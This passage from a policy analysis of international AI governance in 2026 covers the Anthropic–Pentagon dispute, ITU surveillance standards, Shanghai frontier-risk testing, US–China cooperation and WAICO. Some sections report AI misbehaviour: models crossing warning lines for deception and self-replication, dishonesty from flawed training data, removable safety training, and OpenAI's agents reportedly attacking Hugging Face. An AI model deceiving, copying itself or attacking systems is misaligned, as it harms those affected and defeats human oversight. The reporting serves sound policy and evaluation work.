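American agencies can also buy information they would otherwise need a warrant to collect. Apps and data brokers sell records of where phones go and what people read online. A bill to require a warrant for many of these purchases passed the House of Representatives in April 2024 but never became law.

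### Anthropic and the Pentagon

These purchases were central to a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's model, for any lawful purpose, but the company insisted on exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that the law had not kept up with the technology. The government can buy scattered records about people without a warrant, he wrote, and powerful AI can assemble them into a full picture of anyone's life.

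According to the German broadcaster DW, the Pentagon's spokesman replied that the armed forces did not want to use AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal. The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because "mass surveillance" is not a term in American law, as Lawfare points out. Some of what people mean by it is legal, such as filming everyone who approaches the Pentagon and comparing their faces with pictures of known terrorists. Collecting Americans' messages in bulk without warrants is illegal. The analysis of purchased data falls between these two cases, and beSpacific's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* argues that the official assurances depend on leaving such data out of the definition.

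OpenAI said its agreement with the Pentagon barred mass domestic surveillance. But the agreement did not explicitly forbid using purchased data, according to Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026).

Nobody has published evidence that the Pentagon planned to watch Americans with Claude. *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026) reports that Owen Daniels of Georgetown University thought such a plan unlikely, given the restrictions in American law. The Pentagon also had a reasonable argument that elected officials, not a supplier, should decide how the military uses what it buys. Anthropic could have refused the contract, and Amodei accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

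Besides choosing another supplier, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a risk to the national security supply chain under two laws in March. The company says the designations cost it billions of dollars in business. Trump also banned Anthropic across the government. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation, blocked the ban, and found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. The government will probably appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

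On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority rejected the claim of retaliation and accepted the Pentagon's concern that restricted models might shut down during an operation. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In November, Morse predicted that the court would agree to do so (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

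The dispute helps critics of the United States. In the same year that the US government left the coalition behind the guiding principles, it punished a company that would not remove a ban on the mass surveillance of citizens. A foreign buyer might also notice that Anthropic's exception protects only Americans, and not people in Belgrade or Nairobi, since Amodei's statement supports the use of AI for lawful foreign intelligence.

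### How far the objection goes

The objection does show that democratic governments want to keep powers they ask others to give up. The national security exemptions in both the AI Act and the treaty are the clearest evidence, because governments negotiated them deliberately. The objection also weakens the rules in practice, because a police minister who wants a Chinese system can point to London's camera vans without having to prove that London is as bad as Xinjiang.

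The systems still differ in how far people can challenge the state. China sent thousands of people flagged by Xinjiang's surveillance platform to camps, and they had no independent court to appeal to. In Hungary, marchers walked past the cameras, and critics could cite a European law against using them. Anthropic sued the American military, won one case, lost another and kept operating. A Chinese company that publicly refused the Ministry of State Security probably could not do the same. These differences come from courts, a free press and elections more than from any AI rule, which is a reason to doubt that AI rules would do much good in a country without those institutions.

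A rule can be right even when the governments promoting it break it. The Soviet delegates at Belgrade were often right about American racism, but that did not help the dissidents in Soviet prisons. Beijing can make the same kind of reply today, but it would not justify any of the detentions in Xinjiang.

Democracies can best use the objection as a list of things to fix. Congress could require warrants for purchased location data, and the EU could extend its bans to exports, as the European Parliament proposed in 2023. Neither step needs China's agreement or depends on the incident channel. Each would also require the government taking it to give something up, so foreign buyers might take it more seriously than another declaration.

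## Shared technical standards and safety tests

Engineers decide much of what a camera system can do before a government writes rules for it, partly through technical standards that let equipment from different makers work together. Supporters of interoperability want American and Chinese engineers to share standards and tests for AI, because people can agree on a measurement without agreeing on politics. Their argument looks weak for facial recognition and much stronger for testing frontier models for extreme risks.

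### Facial recognition at the International Telecommunication Union

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency with 193 member states, sets standards for technologies such as telephone networks and video. In December 2019, the Financial Times' *Chinese tech groups shaping UN facial recognition standards* described leaked documents in which Chinese companies, including ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom, proposed ITU standards for facial recognition, video monitoring, and the surveillance of cities and vehicles. The United States had already blacklisted ZTE and Dahua, as Segal (2019) noted in *Cyber Week Review*.

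A proposal becomes an ITU standard in four steps:

1. A government, or a company that has joined the ITU, submits a proposal to a study group, a committee of engineers responsible for a subject such as multimedia.
2. If the group accepts the work, an editor revises the text over several meetings, using written contributions from members.
3. The group decides whether the text is purely technical or also affects policy and regulation.
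4. A technical text goes online for four weeks, and the ITU approves it if nobody raises a substantive objection. A text that affects policy goes to member governments for consultation, and any government at the final meeting can block it.

The third step matters a great deal for surveillance because engineers can easily treat a facial recognition standard, which describes files and messages, as purely technical. It may then pass without any government considering what police will do with it. The people most likely to object rarely attend the ITU's standards meetings. Mehwish Ansari of Article 19, a group that defends free expression, said that "virtually no" experts on human rights, consumer protection or data protection are present, according to *Chinese tech companies to shape UN standards on facial recognition* (2023).

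Axios' *China's move on face-recognition standards* (2019) reported that the drafts would have let different companies' surveillance systems work together. This requires one company's camera and another's database to describe a face in the same way. If the common format included a field for ethnicity, every company that followed the standard would have to support that field, even in countries whose police had never asked for it. A format without the field would still help police connect camera networks that different agencies had bought separately, much as the platform in Xinjiang connects cameras to phone and petrol records. It would also help a city drop a Chinese supplier without replacing every camera.

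Poorer countries often adopt ITU standards as national policy because the standards are free and a small ministry may not have the engineers to write its own. SecureIDNews' *Chinese facial recognition technology makes play for global acceptance* reports that the practice is common in parts of Africa, the Middle East and Asia where Beijing has agreed to supply infrastructure and surveillance technology. A Chinese company that helped write a standard will probably already have products that meet it.

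Trade law gives international standards more weight, because a World Trade Organization agreement requires countries to use them rather than domestic ones, to prevent favouritism. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) argues that this lets Chinese actors justify imposing ITU standards, many of which Chinese companies promoted, on foreign companies in China. But it also argues that such misuse is the exception and that the most influential standards bodies still work well.

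It is unclear how many of the leaked drafts the ITU later approved. The number may matter less than the alarm in 2019 suggested, because Chinese companies were already selling these systems abroad, including the cameras in Belgrade, without a common facial recognition standard. Approval would still make the systems easier to combine and give them a United Nations label.

### How Shanghai tests frontier models

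The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, tests American and Chinese models for dangers that neither government wants. It uses a framework it wrote with Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise concerned with AI safety. The framework sets "yellow lines" (early warning signs) and "red lines" (unacceptable outcomes). A model in the green zone needs only standard precautions. One in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and special authorisation, and one in the red zone may face limits on its development or release.

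Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covered seven dangers: hacking, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and collusion between AI agents. No model crossed a red line. Some reasoning models crossed the yellow line for deception or self-replication, but none did for hacking or uncontrolled AI research.

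The laboratory updated five of the seven areas in February 2026. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 13 models, eight Chinese and five American. In one hacking test, an AI agent had to break into a server and find hidden text. The models quickly solved tasks of low and medium difficulty but failed those that needed long plans, and they rarely recovered from their own errors. The testing ended on 31 January, and within months Mythos showed how quickly such a finding can go out of date. A result on deception may last longer. When only 1–5% of a model's training examples were flawed, the model became dishonest on unrelated subjects too.

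Western companies mostly test their own models against their own thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such policies. The table compares these policies with Shanghai's approach.

| | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Main Western companies |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | The seven above | Mainly hacking, biology and automated AI research |
| Thresholds | Yellow and red lines for any model | Each company sets its own |
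| After a model crosses one | Stronger safeguards, then limits on release | Stronger safety, security or oversight |
| Models tested | Many companies' models | The company's own |

Western AI companies disagree a lot about safety thresholds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds that companies chose their thresholds ad hoc and with little justification, and that they differ even in which dangers they cover. It proposes a procedure for converting each company's wording into minimum figures that an auditor could check. Google DeepMind has said that its framework will effectively reduce risk to society only if other developers provide similar protection. A common scale could therefore be useful to American companies, whatever China does.

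Tests with the same name can also measure different things. Shanghai's self-replication test measures whether a model can install a working copy of itself on another machine without human help. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, scores the skills involved separately. In late 2025, it found that five leading models were best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and worse at copying themselves onto the new computers and keeping access to them. An official comparing Shanghai's "yellow zone" rating with the UK's skill scores could not tell whether the two results agreed.

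### The problem of downloadable models

Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and change them, while the best American models run only on computers their developers control. Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) as a companion to Shanghai's framework. It explains why the same test has to work differently for the two kinds of model.

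Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can no longer watch for abuse, block users or correct mistakes. Other people can also remove the model's safety training, in some cases with as few as ten unrelated examples. Testers should therefore attack an open model before measuring what it can do. Tse and colleagues conclude that an open model crosses a danger threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one. They recommend staged or restricted release in the yellow zone and no release in the red zone.

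Z.AI followed a similar course with its model GLM-5.3 in 2026. It first gave the model to vetted security partners, then offered wider access through its own servers, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This is encouraging, though Z.AI is describing its own conduct in a document it helped write. The framework also leaves out loss of control, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes that danger worse. An American reviewer might disagree, since a developer can't switch off a runaway agent on someone else's computer.

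### What Beijing asks developers to test

The Shanghai laboratory is only one of the bodies that influence Chinese policy. TC260, a standards committee under China's internet regulator, published a national AI safety framework in September 2024 that included frontier risks. Version 2.0 followed a year later and grades risks in five levels from "low" to "extremely serious", according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that the framework isn't binding but may show which standards and regulations will come next. TC260 issued version 3.0 in September 2026, shortly before Xi travelled to Washington.

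In November 2025, another state think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), compared Chinese and foreign tests. According to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, CAICT found that the methods overlap but the subjects differ. Foreign tests focus on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus on whether a model complies with Chinese laws, policies and values, which include political censorship.

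CAICT tests for some dangers that the US government would recognise. It examined 15 open coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI and rated two as high risk and nine as medium. People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could cause real harm without changes. An American tester could use these figures without accepting anything else on CAICT's list.

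Concordia AI's monitor scores American and Chinese models on risks in hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control. *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* reported that, in the first results, the GPT and Claude families had consistently low risk scores, while the scores of DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose early and then improved in some areas. Concordia AI is more believable when it reports bad news because it is a Chinese organisation that has published results favourable to American companies. In August 2026, the newsletter reported that the risk scores had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

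### The institutes' network and China's absence

Ten governments coordinate their testing through a network that began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

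The members ran three joint tests between November 2024 and July 2025. One examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third examined AI agents for data leaks, fraud and weak cybersecurity, and its published list of participants included neither China nor the United States.

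In 2026 the network completed its first guide to good practice, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. The guide covers how to define what a test is for, which settings to record and how to score the answers. These details can change a result greatly. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task 20% of the time. A laboratory that gives it one attempt will report a success rate of 20%. One that gives it ten independent attempts and counts at least one success as a pass will report 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Unless both publish the number of attempts, a government could mistake the higher score for evidence of a dangerous new model.

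China's nearest counterpart to the institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which emerged around the time of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It is a coalition of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and mainly represents China in discussions abroad. China is not a member of the network, which the United States built with friendly governments, and neither side seems eager for China to join. The American member, a centre in the Commerce Department, promises to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, according to NIST (2026).

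Beijing's experts prefer a wider forum. In 2025 a committee of the World Internet Conference, which China's internet regulator organises, complained that only a few countries take part in cross-border tests and proposed a system centred on the United Nations. The committee's next report, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), calls for safety tests that produce comparable and reviewable evidence. Its contributors included people from Huawei, Baidu, Cambridge and the British Standards Institution. The report also found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

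If China joined the network, members might avoid the most useful subjects for joint tests, because tests of hacking or fraud can require them to share data they would not give a rival. The network's written guide doesn't have this problem, because a laboratory in Shanghai can follow it without joining. Scientists also meet outside the network. Casper and Mindermann's *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a statement of research priorities, has a steering committee that includes Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai laboratory and Yoshua Bengio, a leading Canadian AI researcher. The document shows that experts can agree, but it doesn't commit any government, because the committee members take part as individuals.

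### Two studies of where rivals could cooperate

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for common ground between the two countries in 44 existing government and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, which they read in the original languages. They sorted 430 passages by the risk or form of governance discussed. Two of the researchers then separately judged how far the countries agreed on each subject, and resolved differences between their judgments by discussion.

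| Agreement | Risks | Forms of governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting many groups |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity; bias; fragile or unexplainable systems | Testing; outside audits; registration; watermarks |
| Weak | Privacy | Liability; disclosure; risk assessments; limits on data or computing power; pilot schemes |

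Agreement was strongest on subjects that hardly anyone opposes. Privacy was the only risk with weak agreement, as one would expect if surveillance is the main dispute. On dangerous capabilities, the two sides often used similar words for different concerns. CAICT, for example, listed hazardous chemicals under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography, while the question in American documents was how much a model would increase a person's ability to make a weapon.

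The study also reflects the situation in early 2024. American executive agencies supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, many of them from a Biden order that Trump has since rescinded. In China, the Shanghai tests came later and are closer to the American approach to dangerous capabilities. Siddiqui and colleagues warn that common ground doesn't show where talks would be most valuable.

Bucknall and colleagues asked how much a government would risk by working with a rival on each of four areas of safety research. They considered four dangers: the work might advance AI in general, help the rival catch up, expose secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm. They reasoned about these risks without trying to measure them.

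| Area | Main danger in working with a rival |
|---|---|
| Ways to verify claims about AI systems | Inspectors may learn secrets, or a partner may build in a hidden flaw |
| Written procedures and good practice | A country may push rules that favour its own companies |
| Shared computers and software | A partner may misuse or tamper with them |
| Methods for testing models | Testing techniques may improve the rival's models |

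They judged verification and written procedures to be easier areas for coordination. Procedures mostly record what both sides already know, so sharing them reveals little. These procedures include a common definition of an AI incident, which the new channel between Washington and Beijing still lacks.

The danger in the last row is real, because work on testing models can also help developers make them more capable. Testers look for ways to bring out a model's best performance. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some products. A good test also gives developers a score to aim for, so a laboratory trying to build a hacking model could use a hacking test to check whether each change had helped.

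American officials faced a similar choice in the early 1960s, when they gave the Soviet Union the basic design of locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues note that the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons. Some AI safety methods may be as easy to separate from the systems they protect, but a test of whether an AI model can design pathogens probably isn't.

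### "AI safety in parallel"

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thinks the United States and China can make progress without a binding agreement. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan 2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each government makes its own AI safer because this serves its own security, whatever the other does. The two sides would meet to exchange warnings and good practice, and to learn how seriously the other takes each danger. The official dialogue would cover sensitive subjects, and unofficial meetings of experts could handle the rest.

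Sheehan doesn't expect American officials to believe Chinese promises. Officials who say they test for a danger can't easily fake a detailed discussion of how they do it, so a meeting shows whether they understand the problem, though not whether they will act. Without such contact, Sheehan argues, leaders on each side will assume that the other has abandoned safety in order to win. Sheehan also rejects trading chips for safety, because a government that treats safety as a concession will do it badly.

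Sheehan would decide which techniques to share by comparing how much they improve safety with how much they improve capability. By this test, a method that made models 25% safer and 2% more capable would be worth giving even to an adversary. The principle is sensible, but nobody can yet measure safety in percentages, and the people who best understand a technique often work for companies that profit from not sharing it. Officials would have to rely on rough judgments like those in Bucknall and colleagues' study.

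Some recent events fit Sheehan's approach. Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public, and Z.AI later released GLM-5.3 in stages, though no treaty required either step. Each company had its own reasons to avoid blame for a wave of cyberattacks.

The approach is weaker where caution puts a country at a disadvantage. If racing is each side's best option whatever the other does, as in a prisoner's dilemma, knowing more about the rival's safety tests won't slow either side down. Sheehan accepts that the approach may not be enough as the technology advances, and treats binding agreements as welcome but not essential for now.

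### Whether sorting by subject is enough

A simple rule would allow cooperation on pathogens and runaway agents but forbid it on facial recognition. The rule works in the clearest cases. A government can recognize that a model has given a stranger working attack code without approving of China's policing. Castro (2025), in *China US Can Compete and Cooperate on AI*, likewise argues that China and the United States can report incidents and test models together without shared laws.

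It is less clear whether manipulation is a shared concern. The Shanghai laboratory tests how well models change people's opinions, and many Western researchers worry about the same ability. But Chinese regulators have long paid special attention to algorithms that can mobilise the public. One government could use a persuasion test to detect foreign propaganda, while another could use it to improve its own.

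Even accurate tests can help the surveillance industry. NIST, the American standards agency, has for years ranked facial recognition software from around the world. Yitu, a supplier to Chinese police, came first in 2018, and the US government blacklisted it in 2019. The ranking helped buyers avoid inaccurate systems, but it also gave Yitu good publicity.

Sorting by subject also gives little guidance on the most serious dangers. Reliability is safe to discuss but has little to do with preventing a pandemic. Biology and hacking are the strongest reasons to cooperate, but they are also the subjects where testing methods reveal the most, so the parties have to decide how much detail to share. They could agree on what counts as a dangerous result and publish the score and the number of attempts, but keep secret the test questions and the techniques for bringing out a model's best performance.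 Canada's safety institute has proposed a similar division for its partners, in which evaluators would explain their methods openly but withhold sensitive biological and cyber data.

Leaving out the details wouldn't make facial recognition standards acceptable, because the shared format is itself part of the surveillance system and would still do harm. Bringing privacy experts into the ITU's meetings would be more useful, as would treating such standards as policy, which would let a government block them.

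Limited detail also makes a test result harder to check. American testers can download most Chinese models and run their own secret questions on them, but Chinese testers can question only the public versions of the best American models, as the Shanghai laboratory did with GPT-5.2 and Claude. They can't see the models that companies keep for internal use or the results of removing the safeguards. With a shared scale, Washington could therefore confirm the evidence about Chinese models itself, while Beijing would have to take much of the American evidence on trust.

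## The United Nations dialogue and China's AI cooperation organisation

Most governments have no frontier models to test and no part in the talks between the United States and China. They can try to influence the rules for AI through the United Nations, where all 193 members have a seat, or through the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China launched in Shanghai in July 2026. China supports both. The United States drafted the first General Assembly resolution on AI in general, but under Trump it rejects global rules.

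### From consensus to a lopsided vote

The General Assembly adopted the American resolution without a vote in March 2024, with China and more than 120 other countries as co-sponsors. In it, governments called on one another to "refrain from or cease" using AI systems that cannot comply with international human rights law. That July, the United States co-sponsored a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build their own AI skills and infrastructure, which the Assembly also adopted without a vote.

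In the Global Digital Compact, a broad UN agreement on technology from September 2024, governments promised to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular discussion of how to govern it. The UN General Assembly set up both in resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025 and limited them to non-military AI. The panel's 40 members serve three-year terms as individuals, and no more than two can come from any one country.

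The United States let that resolution pass, but objected six months later when the Assembly voted on the panel's members. In February 2026, 117 countries voted for the list, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. An American diplomat called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Two Americans were on the list, so the United States was objecting to the UN's role rather than to being left out.

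### Two days in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first international AI forum to seat all 193 UN members alongside companies, academics and civil society. The organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills, computing power and public services) first. Most other groups put safety first. The United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

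The scientific panel presented its first report there. The panel found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, leaving about 10% for everyone else. It also found that the capacity of AI agents to handle software tasks doubles every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling them lag behind. At that rate, the agents' capacity will be about 2.7 to 5.7 times as great by the time the Dialogue next meets, in New York in May 2027. The Assembly has not authorised any later sessions.

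The panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence. Their decision probably protects the panel, but it left the governments in Geneva with an account of the problems and no draft rule to debate. Tanner and colleagues also summarise a discussion held two weeks later, in which experts spoke anonymously. Several called the session a glass half full, and more than one saw it as the first real chance for developing countries to shape global governance. Others found the debate too abstract.

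### Who belongs to WAICO

On 16 July, 29 countries, including China, signed the agreement that founded WAICO, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Asia Times mentions partnerships with 28 nations, probably the same list without China. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* names Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, which also comes to 28.

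Eight more governments signed the agreement on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). On 9 November, the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, Xinhua reported, so at least one other country must have joined. Three days earlier, China's legislature had ratified the agreement in a one-sentence decision, making China the first country to do so.

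No major Western democracy has joined WAICO. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports that the conference where it was launched had official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations, so most delegations left without signing.

### How it works and what it can spend

According to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, the agreement provides for only two organs, a Council that takes the decisions and a Secretariat. There is no separate court or inspectorate. The Council elects its chair at a yearly meeting, taking fair geographical distribution into account. Each member has one vote, according to Sytnik's *Интеллектуальное большинство* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The Council is supposed to decide by consensus and, failing that, apparently by a two-thirds majority.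 If that means two thirds of all 38 founders, a decision needs 26 votes, and any 13 members can block it. At least 13 of the founders are African, so they could block a Chinese proposal if they voted together.

Sytnik doubts that equal votes bring equal influence, because most states only discuss the rules for AI, while a few control the models, computing power, data and standards. Within WAICO, China has most of that control and also hosts the headquarters.

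The most specific offer of resources comes from China rather than from the organisation. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Even if China reserved all the places for the other 37 founders, each country would get about 27 a year. Tanner and colleagues heard experts describe WAICO as more an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. The experts also said that few African countries had joined, which is hard to reconcile with the ten African countries among the first 29 founders.

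WAICO might have more influence through technical work. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a group of post-Soviet communications agencies, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems interoperable and supporting open-source software. Members that adopt a common standard will find it easier to buy from the companies that helped write it, as critics feared with facial recognition at the ITU. The agreement covers only civilian AI, but that includes police cameras. MLex's *Indonesia joins global AI cooperation organization as founding member* (2026) reports that Indonesia's government also emphasised the civilian limit.

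### Where the words agree

Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi proposed in 2023. Xi's initiative is therefore a reasonable guide to the norms Beijing wants WAICO to spread. The table compares the initiative with the UN resolution that Washington drafted.

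| Subject | American-drafted UN resolution, 2024 | Xi's initiative, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights | Stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law | Put people at the centre and respect humanity's rights and interests |
| Sovereignty | Countries follow their own policies and priorities, within international law | Suppliers respect other countries' sovereignty and obey their laws |
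| Surveillance | Avoid "unlawful or arbitrary" interference with privacy | Oppose the illegal collection and use of personal information |
| Access to technology | Help developing countries catch up | The same, without monopolies or "unilateral coercive measures" |
| Safety | Find and reduce risks before release | Test according to the level of risk, and keep AI under human control |

The two texts are close on safety, and the tests at the Shanghai AI Laboratory suggest that some Chinese institutions are sincere about it. On surveillance, they differ over whether only "illegal" data collection is wrong or "arbitrary" collection is too. If only "illegal" collection is wrong, a government can comply by passing a law that lets its police collect everything. The word "arbitrary" prevents this, because the UN committee that interprets the term holds that even lawful interference with privacy must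 be reasonable. China co-sponsored the stronger wording, although it has never ratified the human rights treaty that the wording comes from.

Respect for sovereignty seems courteous in a supplier, but it also gives a company that sells cameras in Belgrade or Nairobi a reason not to ask how the police use them. The passage on access condemns American export controls without naming them. A country that endorses it to get cheap translation software can therefore take a side in the dispute over chips without intending to.

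The Chinese foreign ministry says WAICO follows the "purposes" of the UN Charter. Those purposes include promoting respect for human rights, while sovereign equality and non-interference appear in the Charter's next article, as "principles". Beijing's summary of the agreement does not mention human rights, but a member who wanted to raise them could cite the commitment to the Charter's purposes, much as the Helsinki groups used Principle VII.

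### Signatures at the AI summits

Governments have also negotiated statements at a series of AI summits that began in Britain. None of these statements is binding.

| Summit | Signatories | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Attended but did not sign |
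| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 | Refused | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations | Signed | Signed |

At Bletchley Park, the signatories warned of serious, even catastrophic, harm from frontier models. In Seoul, ministers went further and planned to agree on thresholds for severe risks, but China did not join them. The Paris statement was about "inclusive and sustainable" AI, and the United States declined to sign it after Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation. The New Delhi declaration was mostly about spreading the benefits of AI through voluntary cooperation. The United States and China were both willing to sign a warning that imposed no duties and, later, a promise of benefits, but one of them declined when a statement moved towards specific limits or the other's agenda.

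### Why Washington refuses

Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). Two days later, before meeting Xi, he wrote that he wanted AI left "exactly where it is" and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ [Department of Justice]!" He also claimed that China agreed. Hours later, Xi stood beside him and said that AI must always remain under human control.

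The main American argument is that rules would slow the country that is ahead, and Trump repeated in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). The United States has three quarters of the largest supercomputers' power, so it would bear most of the burden of any limit on computing. American officials also distrust UN majorities on questions of freedom, with some reason. In October 2022 the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17 against debating a report on abuses in Xinjiang. At least nine of WAICO's founders were in that majority, including Pakistan, Indonesia, Uzbekistan and Kazakhstan.

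Relying on the Justice Department is harder to defend. Prosecutors act after the harm, and they can do little about a Chinese laboratory or a model that anyone can download.

Washington's conduct suggests that it objects to international rules only when it doesn't control them. Its export controls bind companies in other countries. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a partnership to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths, which had 24 signatories by the following June. At the June meeting, 34 other countries joined it in a statement favouring rapid growth of AI. Tanner and colleagues report that the first funding notice lists three expected awards of between $1 million and $50 million each, so the American offer to partners is also modest. Many of the partners wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models, because Washington had held up the release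 of Anthropic's Fable 5.

### Why Beijing agrees

China Today's *From solo to symphony* (2026) sums up Xi's speech in Shanghai as a call for a symphony of international cooperation instead of a solo by one country. Global institutions suit Beijing because developing countries hold most of the votes, tend to share its dislike of export controls, and in many cases care more about access than about privacy. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports that China was still criticising those controls when Xi arrived in Washington.

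Some Chinese commentators accuse Washington of wanting global rules. Chen Xia, a columnist quoted in Asia Times, argued before the September summit that the Americans were using the talks to push through regulations that would permanently disadvantage other nations. That claim is hard to reconcile with Trump's speeches, though it describes the effect of export controls fairly well.

China's conduct matches its stated positions most closely on access to AI. Chinese companies give away the weights of strong models, and the experts whom Tanner and colleagues heard thought these releases had done more for other countries than Chinese diplomacy had, though commercial pressure has led some companies to release models in stages. China's record on coercion is worse, since it restricts rare earth exports for leverage, much as the United States restricts chips. China also calls the UN the main channel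 for governing AI, yet it built WAICO outside the UN system. The policing platform in Xinjiang is consistent with Xi's initiative only if whatever Chinese law permits is legitimate.

Third countries don't seem to feel they must choose sides. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and WAICO in July. Serbia, a WAICO founder, is still a candidate for EU membership.

### Amodei's steps and Pakistan's warning

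On 23 September 2026, the UN Security Council heard from Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Roytburg reports that Amodei proposed building international cooperation in steps:

1. Governments would begin with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons.
2. They would then build systems to verify one another's commitments.
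3. A global system would alert governments to AI incidents.

Altman also asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents. He said OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again, which weakens the claim that companies in a race can't slow down.

Amodei's first step is sensible because it names a specific act that no government defends in public. But a 1972 convention already bans biological weapons, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it. A new agreement would add something only if it required specific measures from developers, such as making their models refuse certain requests and testing whether users can remove the refusals. Those requirements are much harder for every country to accept, since developers of open-weight models can't control what users do with the models after downloading them.

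The order of the other steps is also open to question, because an alert system needs a definition and a staffed desk, while verification may need access to data centres. The United States had just proposed an incident channel to China, and the two governments announced one three days later without first building a verification system. A global version would also cover countries such as Australia, which is not part of the bilateral channel.

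Pakistan, a founding member of WAICO, warned the Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg reads this as criticism of American chip controls, or of rules that would favour a few leading models over open ones. Xi's main requests that week included looser chip controls, so the warning also helped China.

That doesn't make it wrong. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, gave the Council an example. When OpenAI's agents attacked his company that summer, his staff tried to defend it with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open Chinese model instead. Roytburg adds that only a few rich companies could easily meet the testing and verification requirements that Amodei and Altman want.

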